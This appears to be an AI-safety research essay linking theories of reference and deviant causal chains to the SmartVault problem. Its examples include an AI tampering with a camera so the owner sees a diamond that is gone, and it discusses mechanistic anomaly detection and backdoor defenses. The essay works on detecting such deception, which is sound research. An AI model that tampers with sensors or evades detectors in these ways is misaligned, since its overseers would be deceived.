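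Lead may be a poor example for this purpose. Radium G is the isotope lead-206, which makes up about a quarter of ordinary lead, and no isotope makes up much more than half. So people had been applying "lead" to Radium G, in a mixture, since antiquity, and the only nature that nearly all the atoms in their samples shared was having 82 protons. On the schema, Soddy was right, whether or not chemists cared. How much a word leaves open depends on what its samples happened to contain, and gold is a better case for LaPorte. It has only one stable isotope, so the old samples don't show whether "gold" named the element or that isotope.

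Schloeder also objects that LaPorte treats this openness as a form of vagueness. Surrogacy made it unclear whether "mother" applies to the woman who provides the egg or the woman who gives birth, but neither is a borderline mother in the way that a man with thinning hair is borderline bald. Similarly, a reporter would be wrong to tell the vault's owner that a laboratory stone is 70% a diamond, because the stone is entirely a diamond on one reading and not one at all on another.

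### What a truthful reporter should say

Field's rule suggests how to answer a question about "a diamond" when the context doesn't settle which reading is meant. If the answer is the same on every reading that the old usage left open, the reporter says "yes" or "no" accordingly. Otherwise, it describes the stone.

| On the pedestal | Any four-bonded carbon lattice | Cubic lattice | Cubic lattice, mined | Report |
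|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined diamond | yes | yes | yes | "Yes" |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | yes | yes | no | "A diamond grown in a laboratory" |
| Lonsdaleite | yes | no | no | "Carbon bonded as in diamond, in a different lattice" |
| Moissanite | no | no | no | "No" |

Suppose the predictor assigns a 5% chance that the pedestal holds a mined diamond, 90% that it holds a laboratory-grown one and 5% that it holds moissanite. The probability of "yes" is 5% on the strictest reading and 95% on the other two. As in the case of the falsely accused jeweller, the reporter should not average these probabilities but say that the stone is almost certainly a laboratory-grown diamond.

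If the vault's search needs a single number, the lowest is the safest, because a higher one would lead the search to favor plans that replace mined stones with cheaper ones. But with the lowest number, the search will also reject plans that would have satisfied an owner who only wanted to cut glass.

The table lists only the three readings that people in the diamond trade or in mineralogy might care about. An AI could add thousands more, most based on differences in isotopes or defects that no owner would want to hear about. To decide which ones to mention, it needs to know what people want diamonds for, which it can't learn from the stones themselves.

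## Misidentified samples and the disjunction problem

So far, every stone on the jeweller's tray has been a diamond, but real jewellers make mistakes. When a jeweller mistakes moissanite for a diamond and says "diamond", the moissanite causes her to use the word, just as diamonds do on other days. If a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, "diamond" seems to refer to anything that is either diamond or moissanite, so she hasn't made a mistake.

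Jerry Fodor made this difficulty well known as the *disjunction problem*. His *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) is about symbols in the mind, not spoken words. On the simplest causal theory, a mental symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, imagines a cow that looks like a horse. The cow causes the symbol that was supposed to mean "horse", so the theory implies that the symbol means "horse or cow" and that the thought is true. The same reasoning would turn every misidentification into the correct use of a symbol with a broader meaning.

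A symbol can also have the wrong sort of cause when nobody is mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog, without believing anything false. The causal procedure already excludes such cases because hearing a question is not a grounding, but it still includes the moissanite, since the jeweller was in causal contact with the stone and applied the word to it.

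Fodor wanted to explain meaning without mentioning what anyone means or intends. An AI translating a human word needs only the right answer, so it can use anything it knows about people's intentions. Some objections to the proposed repairs are therefore weaker for translation.

### A thousand stones

Suppose the developers' groundings are 1,000 stones that a jeweller has called "diamond". Of these, 970 are diamonds and 30 are moissanite. An AI that models both minerals and jewellers in detail could represent at least three things that her word might refer to.

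| Candidate | Uses that it fits |
|---|---|
| Diamond | 970 |
| Diamond or moissanite | 1,000 |
| Looks like diamond to a jeweller | 1,000 |

A reporter trained to match her labels does better with either of the last two, just as human error gives B an advantage over D in the vault model.

The stones she rejected may help decide between "diamond" and "diamond or moissanite". If she examined 300 pieces of moissanite and rejected 270 of them, "diamond or moissanite" is wrong about those 270 stones, while "diamond" is wrong only about the 30 she accepted. But if she saw only 30 pieces and accepted them all, her rejections are no evidence against the disjunction. Her error is then systematic, and the disjunction will keep predicting what she says about new stones. "Looks like diamond to a jeweller" fits her behaviour in both cases. The repairs below have to work when the error is systematic.

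### A clean learning period

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, based his theory on information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he holds that a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F, given the signal, is 1. Knowing that a ball was drawn from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, for example, doesn't tell you that it is red. By this standard, the jeweller's "diamond" doesn't carry the information that a stone is a diamond, because the probability is only 0.97. It carries the information that the stone is diamond or moissanite.

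Dretske makes room for error by separating learning from later use. A teacher shows a child birds and other things until the child can pick out the birds. By then, something in the child's head has developed to carry the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later calls an airplane "bird", that is a misrepresentation.

Suppose the jeweller learned the word from 200 stones that a laboratory had confirmed were diamonds, and met the 30 pieces of moissanite only afterwards. Applying the word to the moissanite now counts as an error. But someone had to screen the training stones, because if her teacher had picked 200 of the 1,000 at random, the chance of avoiding all the moissanite would have been about one in 900. And for an AI that looks only at the clean stones, the three candidates tie, since each fits all 200.

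Fodor objected that it is unclear when learning ends, and that what happens just before the end could easily have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a student who has learned a symbol for dogs and sees a fox immediately after training. If the fox had appeared just before training ended, the student would have responded the same way, so it seems equally fair to say the student learned "fox or dog".

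Dretske's own test of what someone has learned gives the same result for the jeweller. To check that a child has learned "water" and not "contains oxygen atoms", he suggests testing the child on rust and air. If we test the jeweller on moissanite, she says "diamond" because of how the stone looks, so the test favours the third candidate.

One could reply that her teacher meant to teach her a word for diamonds. Fodor would not allow this reply, because it relies on an intention. A translator can allow it, but the AI must then work out what the teacher meant by "diamond", which raises the same question about an earlier speaker.

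### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, is *asymmetric dependence*. Moissanite prompts people to say "diamond" only because diamonds do, but diamonds would prompt the word whether or not moissanite did. On his theory, a symbol means X if it is a law that Xs cause the symbol, and anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do, while the Xs don't depend on the other causes in return. An AI that applied this to the jeweller's word would have to evaluate two counterfactuals in its own model:

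1. If diamonds did not prompt people to say "diamond", moissanite would not either.
2. If moissanite did not prompt people to say "diamond", diamonds would not either.

The word means diamond only if the first is true and the second is false. Suppose that in the AI's model, a stone's kind determines its appearance, and its appearance prompts the word. The AI could make three simple changes.

| Change in the AI's model | Do diamonds still prompt "diamond"? | Does moissanite? |
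|---|---|---|
| People stop saying "diamond" when they see that look | no | no |
| Diamonds lose the look | no | yes |
| Moissanite loses the look | yes | no |

Both counterfactuals are true if the AI changes how people respond to the look. The first is false if the AI changes the diamonds instead, and the second is false if it changes the moissanite. To get Fodor's result, the AI has to change people's response for the first counterfactual and the moissanite for the second. Robert Cummins noticed this in *Covariance II*, a chapter that uses mice and shrews as its example. He conceded that a defender could specify separate rules for the two counterfactuals, but doubted that the resulting theory would still explain what a symbol means. If the AI changed the diamonds for the first and people's response for the second, the word would mean moissanite.

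Fodor's version avoids separate rules by comparing two possible situations, one in which only diamonds prompt the word and one in which moissanite does and diamonds don't. If the first is closer to the actual situation, the word means diamond. The first seems close, because jewellers could learn to tell the stones apart with a magnifying glass, through which the edges of a moissanite's facets look doubled. But they could also then use the word only for moissanite. We think this less likely because we already know that they use "diamond" to mean diamond, and critics object that Fodor's theory relies on such facts about meaning.

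An AI is better placed here than Fodor because it can use its model of jewellers to predict which stones they would go on calling diamonds, without first translating the word. This also meets the demand in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* to check whether the dependence holds in actual cases, not just in hypothetical cases that satisfy Fodor's conditions.

The prediction is useful only if people could learn to tell the two apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when nobody could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, if either had stopped prompting people to say "jade", the other would have too, so the theory doesn't let us conclude that the word meant either one. Putnam raises a similar problem in *A Theory of Reference*, a lecture on Fodor. People who pretend to be soldiers prompt others to say "soldier". Others would need extraordinary abilities never to be fooled,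 so the closest situation in which pretenders don't prompt the word may be one in which its meaning has changed and real soldiers don't prompt it either.

Boghossian imagines a more extreme case, a liquid called ABC that differs from water only under gravity so strong that no human could survive to measure it. Traces of ABC in lakes and rivers occasionally prompt people to say "water". Boghossian thinks "water" doesn't refer to ABC, which he considers an impurity, like pyrites among samples of gold. Fodor's theory can't exclude ABC, because people could do nothing to distinguish it from water. Fodor later added the condition that things of the relevant kind must actually have caused some uses of the symbol. This excludes ABC if it exists only on Pluto, but not if it is in the lakes. Likewise, it excludes imitations that have never reached the jeweller's tray, but not the 30 that have.

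The third candidate, the look of a diamond, is harder to rule out. If stones with that look stopped prompting "diamond", diamonds would stop prompting it too. But if diamonds lost the look, other stones that had it would still prompt the word. Asymmetric dependence therefore seems to imply that "diamond" refers to the look. Fodor replied that no single look is involved, since almost any glimpse of a cow can make someone think of cows, given suitable background beliefs. He denied that a basic symbol could mean an open-ended list of such glimpses. But an AI that predicts jewellers well may have compressed the whole list into one variable, in which case his reply no longer rules out the list as the meaning.

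The use of "diamond" also has causes that have nothing to do with the stone. Putnam points out that nobody would say "cat" today if earlier speakers of English hadn't used the word. Cats can prompt people to say it only because of those speakers, but the speakers' influence doesn't depend on cats. An AI that gave equal weight to every cause in its model might conclude that "diamond" refers to the past behaviour of English speakers.

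It can help to ask instead how the word would have developed if different stones had existed. Without diamonds, there would have been no word for moissanite to prompt, whereas without moissanite the word would have developed just as it did. Fodor rejects using this kind of historical dependence to settle meaning, because Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell only because they salivated at food, yet salivation doesn't mean food. This objection is less damaging for a word, whose history already matters on Kripke's account. But the AI must look at the right history, which may not be the speaker's own. Cummins describes a girl, Broomhilda, who learns to catch mice by practising on shrews, in a tribe that may not have seen a mouse for generations. Similarly, if an apprentice jeweller practised only on moissanite because diamonds cost too much, her own history would suggest that her word means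 moissanite, although the history of the trade would show that it means diamond.

### Ideal conditions

Another repair is to count only what people would say under ideal conditions of observation. If the jeweller looked at all 1,000 stones through a magnifying glass in good light, she would presumably notice the doubled edges on 30 of them and stop calling those diamonds. The meaning "diamond" would then fit every remaining use of the word.

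It is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing what the word refers to. Magnification is useful if the word excludes moissanite. A test that separates mined stones from laboratory-grown ones is useful only if the word also excludes laboratory-grown stones. Putnam makes a similar point with an invented word, "superbillionaire", for people worth at least a hundred billion dollars. If they all hid the size of their fortunes, they might never prompt anyone to use the word. They would prompt its use if people knew the relevant facts, but we can't tell which facts are relevant without interpreting the word.

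People with sharp eyes can also misidentify things in good light because, as Boghossian stresses, what they conclude from an observation depends on their other beliefs. Someone in Australia who sees a currawong, a black and white bird, may call it a magpie because she thinks there are no currawongs in Australia. A jeweller could notice the doubled edges and still say "diamond" because she believes that some diamonds have them. To rule this out, the AI would have to remove her false beliefs about diamonds, which again requires knowing what diamonds are.

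The AI could predict what she would say after learning what each stone is made of. If she would take back the word for the 30 pieces of moissanite, that is good evidence that she was trying to use it for something else. But this is evidence about how she would correct herself, so it can't help with differences she would never learn to care about.

### Counting the stones

Kripke and Putnam both hold that a word refers to the nature most of its samples share, which requires no ideal observer. In the example, 97% of the stones share the diamond lattice, so the other 30 were misidentified, even though the jeweller could not have known. "Diamond" does not refer to whatever looks like diamond to a jeweller, because that describes stones' effect on people, not their underlying nature. The same rule applies to ABC, since nearly all the liquid in the lakes is H2O.

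This is the most successful of the four repairs, but it works only if the AI can tell a shared nature from a mere disjunction. Moissanite makes that difficult. Each of its carbon atoms bonds to four silicon atoms and each silicon atom to four carbon atoms, so every atom has four neighbours, as in diamond. An AI might well have a single variable for this arrangement, which helps explain why all 1,000 stones are hard. But pure silicon has the same arrangement, and people don't call it diamond. The narrower candidate, diamond alone, also explains why 970 of the stones are harder than the other 30.

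The rule sets no minimum size for the majority, so although a split of 970 to 30 is easy to judge, one of 600 to 400 would not be. Boghossian suggests that we may be tempted to let the word cover both natures if the samples turn out to have about two, and that the word refers to nothing if the samples are a complete jumble.

It also matters whether the AI counts stones or uses of the word "diamond". Suppose the jeweller calls each of the 970 diamonds a diamond once and then sells it. The 30 pieces of moissanite stay in the shop window, where sales staff call each of them a diamond 50 times. The word has then been used 1,500 times for moissanite and 970 times for diamond. Kripke's wording supports counting stones, because the baptism concerns items and not remarks about them.

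### Words without stones

An AI trained mainly on text may know thousands of uses of "diamond" but very little about the stones it refers to. Suppose it has read 1,000 sales listings for the jeweller's stones and has laboratory reports on 40 of them. If someone chose the 40 at random, about one should be moissanite, and the AI can safely conclude that most of the untested stones are diamonds. The AI can apply the majority rule without knowing which stones are fake, so a small random sample is enough.

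But dealers are more likely to pay for a report on a stone they doubt. If half of the 40 reports are for moissanite, an AI that ignored how the dealers chose the stones would conclude that the word "diamond" had been applied to two minerals about equally often. With no reports, the AI would have no independent evidence about what was in the boxes, only listings from sellers who believed the stones were diamonds. The meaning "believed to be diamond by the seller" would then fit every listing.

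### One stone or the whole kind

Discarding the outliers corrects *local* misidentification, in which people are wrong about particular samples but right about most. It can't correct *general* misidentification, in which a whole community applies a word to the wrong kind of thing, because any correct samples are then the outliers.

Suppose that everything people call "gold" in a remote valley is pyrite. If they invented the word and have never met anyone who uses it for gold, their word refers to pyrite and they aren't mistaken. An AI should translate it as "pyrite", even though it sounds like our word "gold". If they learned the word last year from traders who had long used it for gold, they are mistaken about every nugget in the valley. The valley's samples are the same in both cases, so an AI would have to find out where the word came from to tell them apart.

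The answer is less clear if the valley then loses contact with the traders. Suppose the word arrives with 9,000 groundings in real gold, and the people of the valley add 1,000 in pyrites every year. If "almost all" means at least 90%, the word refers to gold for the first year. Pyrites reaches 90% of the samples only after 81 years, and during the 80 years in between, the majority rule gives no single referent. If someone in the valley asked an AI about a nugget during those years, the AI should say that it is pyrites, and that the traders who brought the word used it for a different substance.

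## Deviant causal chains

When people in the valley call pyrites gold, the wrong substance causes them to use the word. A causal theory also has to deal with cases where the right thing has the right effect, but by a route that shouldn't count. Philosophers call such a route a *deviant causal chain*, and Davidson published the standard example in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His wish caused what he wished for, but he didn't let go intentionally.

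A causal chain can also deviate after someone has acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets the climber beside another of Davidson's cases, in which a gunman fires at a man and misses badly, but the shot frightens some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired on purpose and wanted the man dead, but the death didn't happen in the way he planned.

Davidson said the causal chain must follow "the right sort of route" and thought it hopeless to specify that route. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends this pessimism and notes that causal theories of reference and perception have the same problem.

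### Groundings and present judgements

Suppose a diamond falls off a high shelf and hits a jeweller on the head. She hallucinates a diamond on the counter and says "diamond". A diamond caused her to use the word, but she would have said the same if a paperweight had hit her. Counting the event as a grounding does no harm when the object is a diamond, but it would add a false sample if the object were a paperweight. The majority rule can tolerate a few such errors, but not if most of the groundings came about in this way, so the causal procedure needs some way to exclude such causal routes.

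A deviant causal chain behind a present judgement doesn't change what the words refer to. By the time the vault's owner looks at her monitor, "diamond" already has its referent, whatever chain leads from the pedestal to her belief. If a blow to the head makes her say "There's a diamond", and there is one, she has said something true. The deviant chain does matter to whether she sees the diamond, whether she knows it's there, and whether she would find out if it were removed.

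### Seeing by the wrong route

In a 1961 paper on the causal theory of perception, Grice imagined a man who seems to see a clock on a shelf. There is a clock there, but an expert is producing the man's impression by stimulating his cortex, and the impression would persist if someone took the clock away. Grice thought we would be inclined to deny that the man sees the clock, because it plays no part in producing his impression.

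Many things that a viewer doesn't see also help cause his visual impressions, such as his own eyes. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that the thing seen affects only some of the viewer's impressions, while the state of his eyes affects them all. Grice answered with the example of a dark night on which several concealed torches each light a different object. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, so the torch meets Price's condition, but the viewer doesn't see it. Grice preferred to use examples to indicate the right kind of causal connection. The object must contribute to the impression in the way a hand does when its owner looks at it in good light, "whatever that kind of way may be", and specialists can work out what that way is.

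In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) starts from the simple account that someone sees if the scene before his eyes causes a matching visual experience. He then describes a blind man with electrodes in his brain that, when switched on, give him the experience of a certain landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing a landscape just like that one on a bright day. The scene causes a matching experience, but he doesn't see.

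Lewis argues that seeing doesn't require the normal process, with light, a lens and a retina, because a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes would let the blind see. How often a process works doesn't matter either. Someone whose prosthetic eye has a loose wire sees while the wire touches its contact, even if that happens only once.

Lewis concludes that seeing depends on what would have happened if the scene had been different. There must be a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that

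1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
2. any two scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

The man with the light meter fails this test, because a bright car park would have given him the same landscape. The test allows exceptions, since a viewer can see now even if a laser beam would have blinded him. It also allows borderline cases, because the size of the class, the number of subclasses and the closeness of the match can all vary.

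### Three cases in the vault

We can apply Lewis's test to the SmartVault by replacing the visual experience with the owner's video. In each of the following cases, the owner sees a diamond on her monitor and correctly says that there is one on the pedestal.

- *The old picture.* A tamperer has cut the camera's feed and replaced it with a still picture of the diamond. He meant to steal the stone that night, but the police arrested him on the way.
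- *The identical stone.* A thief takes the owner's diamond on Monday and on Tuesday returns a different diamond of the same size, cut and colour. Nobody touches the camera.
- *The schedule.* A tamperer puts a screen in front of the camera and displays what he expects the pedestal to look like. He has the cleaning schedule, which lists when staff will take the diamond away and bring it back, and he makes the screen follow it.

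| Case | Causal standard: is a diamond there? | Lewis's test: does she see it? | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old picture | yes | no | She is right by luck |
| Identical stone | yes | yes | She sees a diamond, but not hers |
| Schedule | yes | no | She is watching a forecast |

The causal standard gives "yes" each time because the answer depends only on whether the thing on the pedestal has the nature that "diamond" refers to. If the question were about *her* diamond, the answer would be "no" after the swap. Lewis's test gives the same result before and after the swap, as it should, because no one can see the difference.

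The schedule case follows one of Lewis's, in which a computer predicts a man's hallucinations and lights up a screen in front of him to match. In one sense, the owner's video depends on the pedestal, because if the pedestal were empty, the schedule would have listed it as empty and the screen would show it empty. Lewis excludes this kind of reasoning, which he calls *backtracking* because it runs from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect. In a causal model, if we set D to 0 and leave the schedule unchanged, the video still shows a diamond.

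Records of the video wouldn't reveal any of this. If staff kept to the schedule for 1,000 hours, the screen would match the pedestal the whole time, as it would with a working camera. The screen and the pedestal would differ only when someone moved the diamond off schedule, as a thief would. The screen would also spoil any groundings that developers collected during those hours, because the labels would trace back to the schedule and not to the diamond.

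Lewis calls another of his cases hard. Suppose the camera works, but a device watches the pedestal, ready to put the old picture on the monitor if the diamond goes. The diamond stays where it is, so the device does nothing. On Lewis's test the owner doesn't see the diamond, because the video would have been the same without it. Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replied that someone in this position does see. (Le Catt was Lewis himself, writing under his cat's name.)

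The reply uses the stages between the diamond and the video. Let C be the signal that leaves the camera. If the diamond had been gone, C would have been 0. If C alone had been 0, with the diamond in place and the device therefore idle, the video would have shown an empty pedestal. So the video depends on C, and C depends on D, although the video doesn't depend on D. Le Catt counts this *stepwise* dependence as enough for seeing. That seems right about what the owner sees tonight, but Lewis's original test matters more for her security, because the video could never have shown her a theft.

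### Why things look as they do

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the right route with an example instead of trying to define it. Their appendix on narrow elicitation begins with the story a person has in mind when a predicted video shows people who look safe: the AI met those people's needs, they went on living normally, and working sensors recorded it. The appendix then lists other histories that would produce the same video. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The people might be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

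The reporter has to distinguish the expected history from all of these rivals. It doesn't have to identify which one is true. Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer "it just happened by chance", as long as the owner learns that the expected history is false.

In each rival history, someone has to do extra work to make things look normal. A moving picture could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their business, someone made sure it did. The same applies to the thief's identical stone. Suppose one diamond in 10,000 would pass for the owner's on video. If yesterday's stone is still on the pedestal, the resemblance needs no further explanation. If it is a different stone, someone probably searched through thousands or had one cut to order, and that effort is part of why it looks the same.

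Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a chair. Their AI describes the world as constantly changing fields and may have no variable for an object that persists. If a person asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still say "yes", because in her model, its being the same chair explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with one chosen to match, the explanation that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it would be unambiguously wrong. If someone replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it was the "same" chair, but that explanation would still be wrong.

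Lewis's test can't yield this verdict. If the old chair had been scratched, whoever replaced it would have looked for a scratched one, so the new chair's appearance depends on the old chair's about as closely as if they were the same chair. Lewis accepts any causal route that preserves this dependence and sees no need to limit how a prosthetic eye might work. This is reasonable for seeing, because information about the scene is what matters there. But the owner of a diamond wants that particular stone, and a thief who keeps a substitute looking like it can stop at any time.

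In the strawberry case, Christiano and colleagues carry the questions further back, from the strawberry to its plant and from the plant to its seed. If the AI made the strawberry from scratch by methods the owner couldn't follow, the best answer available to her may be that something beyond her understanding happened. The AI might also have made the plant, by assembling something with the right DNA, so it isn't enough for her to learn that someone picked the strawberry from one. Their procedure amounts to a rule with two clauses. Something passes if

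1. it existed before the AI did anything unusual in the world, or
2. it grew in the usual way from something that passes.

Suppose the AI starts acting in January and someone picks a strawberry in June. If the plant grew in the usual way from a seed saved the previous autumn, the seed passes by the first clause, and the plant and the strawberry pass by the second. A perfect copy that the AI assembled atom by atom fails. A mined diamond passes by the first clause because it is far older than any AI. The rule is stricter than the causal standard, which would accept a diamond that the AI made yesterday, so it would reject some plans that an owner who wanted any good diamond would have liked.

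This approach covers only histories that the owner can understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer to decide five years later that he should spend his time making paperclips. He can look over those five years and find nothing wrong. The reporter can't help him either, because narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish random noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing him with the versions of himself who saw other advertisements. He would have been indifferent between the advertisements in advance, and nearly all of those versions would think the paperclips a bad outcome. They call this their best guess and expect it to be difficult to formalize.

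### What makes a route the usual one

The strawberry rule relies on the phrase "in the usual way", and Lewis saw a dilemma in defining "the standard process" of seeing. If it is the process that involves light and the retina, until recently nobody knew enough to have the concept of seeing. If it is whichever process is most common, a hallucination could count as seeing if the process that produced it became the most common one.

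He thought one could avoid the dilemma by tying the phrase to the process that is *actually* common, as Kripke's stick fixes the length of a metre. But if a few people turned out to have visual systems that work on different principles, Lewis thinks they would plainly still see. We could widen the standard process to include theirs, but only because we already know that people can see that way.

Frequency is an especially bad guide in the vault. If the tamperer's screen was up for 900 of the last 1,000 hours, the screen is the normal route and the working camera is the deviant one. An AI could make its tampering normal just by tampering often. (The commonest route may also shift innocently as people learn more about the world from AI reports.)

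The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others define what is normal for a mechanism by what it did in the past that caused it to survive and spread. What is normal in this sense can be rare. Fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, for example, though most sperm never reach one. But a prosthetic eye has no evolutionary history, and neither does the vault's camera. We could appeal to what their designers built them for, but then the AI would have to interpret the designers' intentions. The definition also doesn't apply to a diamond that stays on its pedestal overnight, because the diamond isn't performing any function.

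It seems better to define the usual way by pointing to trusted cases. It is whatever made a diamond appear on the video in *these* 1,000 scenes, which the developers watched closely while a weak AI ran the vault. This follows Grice's suggestion and resembles Kripke's baptism, except that the sample is a mechanism instead of a lump of gold. The definition isn't circular, because nobody has to describe the mechanism.

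Keil criticises philosophers who leave such blanks for specialists to fill. He argues that there is no natural difference between normal and deviant chains, just as there is none between a medicine's main effect and its side effects, which differ only in whether anyone wants them. This is a good objection to anyone who expects physiologists to find what is deviant about the climber's nerves, but it is weaker against the developers, who only need to know whether two pictures came about in the same way.

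"The same way" brings back the qua problem, though. The trusted scenes share a particular lens, daytime lighting and a diamond that nobody moves. On a strict reading, a picture taken after someone changes the lens counts as produced in a new way, as does nearly everything else the vault will record. On a loose reading, such as "light from the thing on the pedestal reached the camera", a picture of a fake counts as produced in the usual way.

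### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, Christiano proposed an engineering version of the comparison with trusted cases, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. For the vault, it would work roughly like this:

1. Collect trusted scenes in which the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find out what in the predictor's internal computation explains why those forecasts show a diamond.
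3. For each new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond in the forecast.
4. If it doesn't, reject the plan.

In the vault model, V is 1 in clean scenes because D is 1. When D is 0 and T is 1, that explanation fails, so the detector rejects the plan. The developers don't have to identify D or T, as they would to test variables by intervention. But they learn only that something unusual has happened, and new lighting might set off the detector as easily as a theft.

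False alarms may do little harm here. Suppose the search covers a million plans, 10 of which involve tampering, and the detector catches all 10 but also rejects 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. That still leaves roughly 990,000 harmless plans to choose from. Missing even one of the 10 would be much worse, because the search may select that plan if its video looks best.

Finding the explanation in the second step is the hard part, and the Alignment Research Center's current work on mechanistic explanations of neural networks is partly an attempt to make it possible. The detectors that researchers can build now mostly replace the explanation with statistics. A simple one records the network's internal activations h on trusted inputs, calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and gives each new input the score

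d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

which is large when the activations are far from their usual pattern.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors using a wide variety of features and scores on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the methods might suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and evaluations. Even the successes are hard to interpret, because if the errors always come with a particular name in the prompt, a detector may respond to the name rather than to a change in how the model reaches its answer.

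Some mechanisms may have no efficient detector. Christiano has illustrated this worry with tests for prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, for every whole number a that isn't a multiple of n. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, gives the same result for every a that shares no prime factor with it, though for a different reason. Other fast tests show that 561 is not prime, but there is no guarantee that such a test exists for every pair of mechanisms in a neural network.

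Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) prove a related result in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a secret input, and a defender who has the altered function must recognise that input when it arrives. An efficient defence exists if the original function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn, but under certain cryptographic assumptions there is none for general polynomial-size circuits.

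### A simulator behind the camera

Comparing new scenes with trusted ones also assumes that the AI is roughly right about what produced the trusted ones. Arbital's warning about distant superintelligences gives a reason to doubt this. If an AI came to believe that such a superintelligence was simulating it, it would trace every picture of a diamond to the simulator, including the pictures in the trusted scenes. A reporter that checked for the expected history would then reject every plan, because in the AI's model no camera had ever recorded a diamond. A detector that compared new scenes with trusted ones would find the same source behind both and might accept whatever the simulator chose to show.

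The reporter could instead answer assuming there is no simulator. Suppose the AI thinks it is 99% likely to be in a simulation, and that if it isn't, there is a 2% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal. The reporter would then give 2% as its answer. The owner loses little, since the answer can protect her diamond only if she has a real vault. But the developers would first have to find the part of the AI's model that represents being in a simulation, and they have no labelled examples of that.

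## Matching variables by causal abstraction

Developers who look inside a network for the part that represents a diamond, or a tampered camera, need a test that a wrong candidate would fail. They can change the candidate and check that everything else changes as it should. This is stricter than checking for agreement with human labels, a test that B passes. Researchers have made the stricter test exact with *causal abstraction*, a relation that holds between a simple causal model and a detailed one when matching interventions on both give the same results.

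### Models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with equations that compute some of them from others. A *context* sets the values that the equations don't compute. In the vault model, the context determines whether the diamond is there (D) and whether someone has tampered with the camera (T). The equations V = max(D, T), B = V and L = B then compute V, B and L.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If the diamond is in place and we set B to 0, the label becomes "no", but the video still shows a diamond. Observing that B is 0 would be evidence that the diamond had gone, but setting B to 0 gives us no evidence about the diamond.

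Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two models with different variables describe the same system. They use a map τ, which turns each detailed state into a simple one, and a second map ω, which does the same for interventions. The simple model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if intervening and then mapping always gives the same result as mapping and then intervening. For models without chance, the condition is

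τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

where M_L is the detailed model, M_H the simple one, u a context, i an intervention, and τ_U the translation of contexts.

In their example of a failure, doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials disagreed about whether raising it did harm. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite results, so no equation from the total to heart disease can be right for both.

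In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that this definition is too permissive. If only one context occurs and nobody intervenes, two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other. They therefore required that τ itself determine which interventions match, and that every simple state correspond to some detailed one. The version they expected to be most useful is *constructive abstraction*, which sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, computes each simple variable from its own group, ignores any variables left over, and allows every intervention on the simple model.

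### A grid with four cells

Suppose the vault's floor is a two-by-two grid. The detailed model has a variable for each cell, C₁ to C₄, which is 1 if the cell holds a diamond. C₁ represents the pedestal's cell. The model also has T and V, with V = max(C₁, T), because the camera points at the pedestal. The simple model has only D, T and V, with V = max(D, T). The map sets D equal to C₁, copies T and V, and drops the other three cell variables, which reduces 64 possible states to 8.

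Take a context in which the only diamond is on the pedestal and nobody has touched the camera, and intervene by emptying the pedestal.

- *Intervene, then map.* All four cells are now 0 and T is 0, so V is 0. The map turns this into D = 0, T = 0, V = 0.
- *Map, then intervene.* The simple model starts with D = 1 and T = 0. The matching intervention sets D to 0, so V = max(0, 0) = 0, and the result is again D = 0, T = 0, V = 0.

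The same holds for every other context and intervention. For instance, putting a diamond in cell 3 changes nothing in the simple model or the video.

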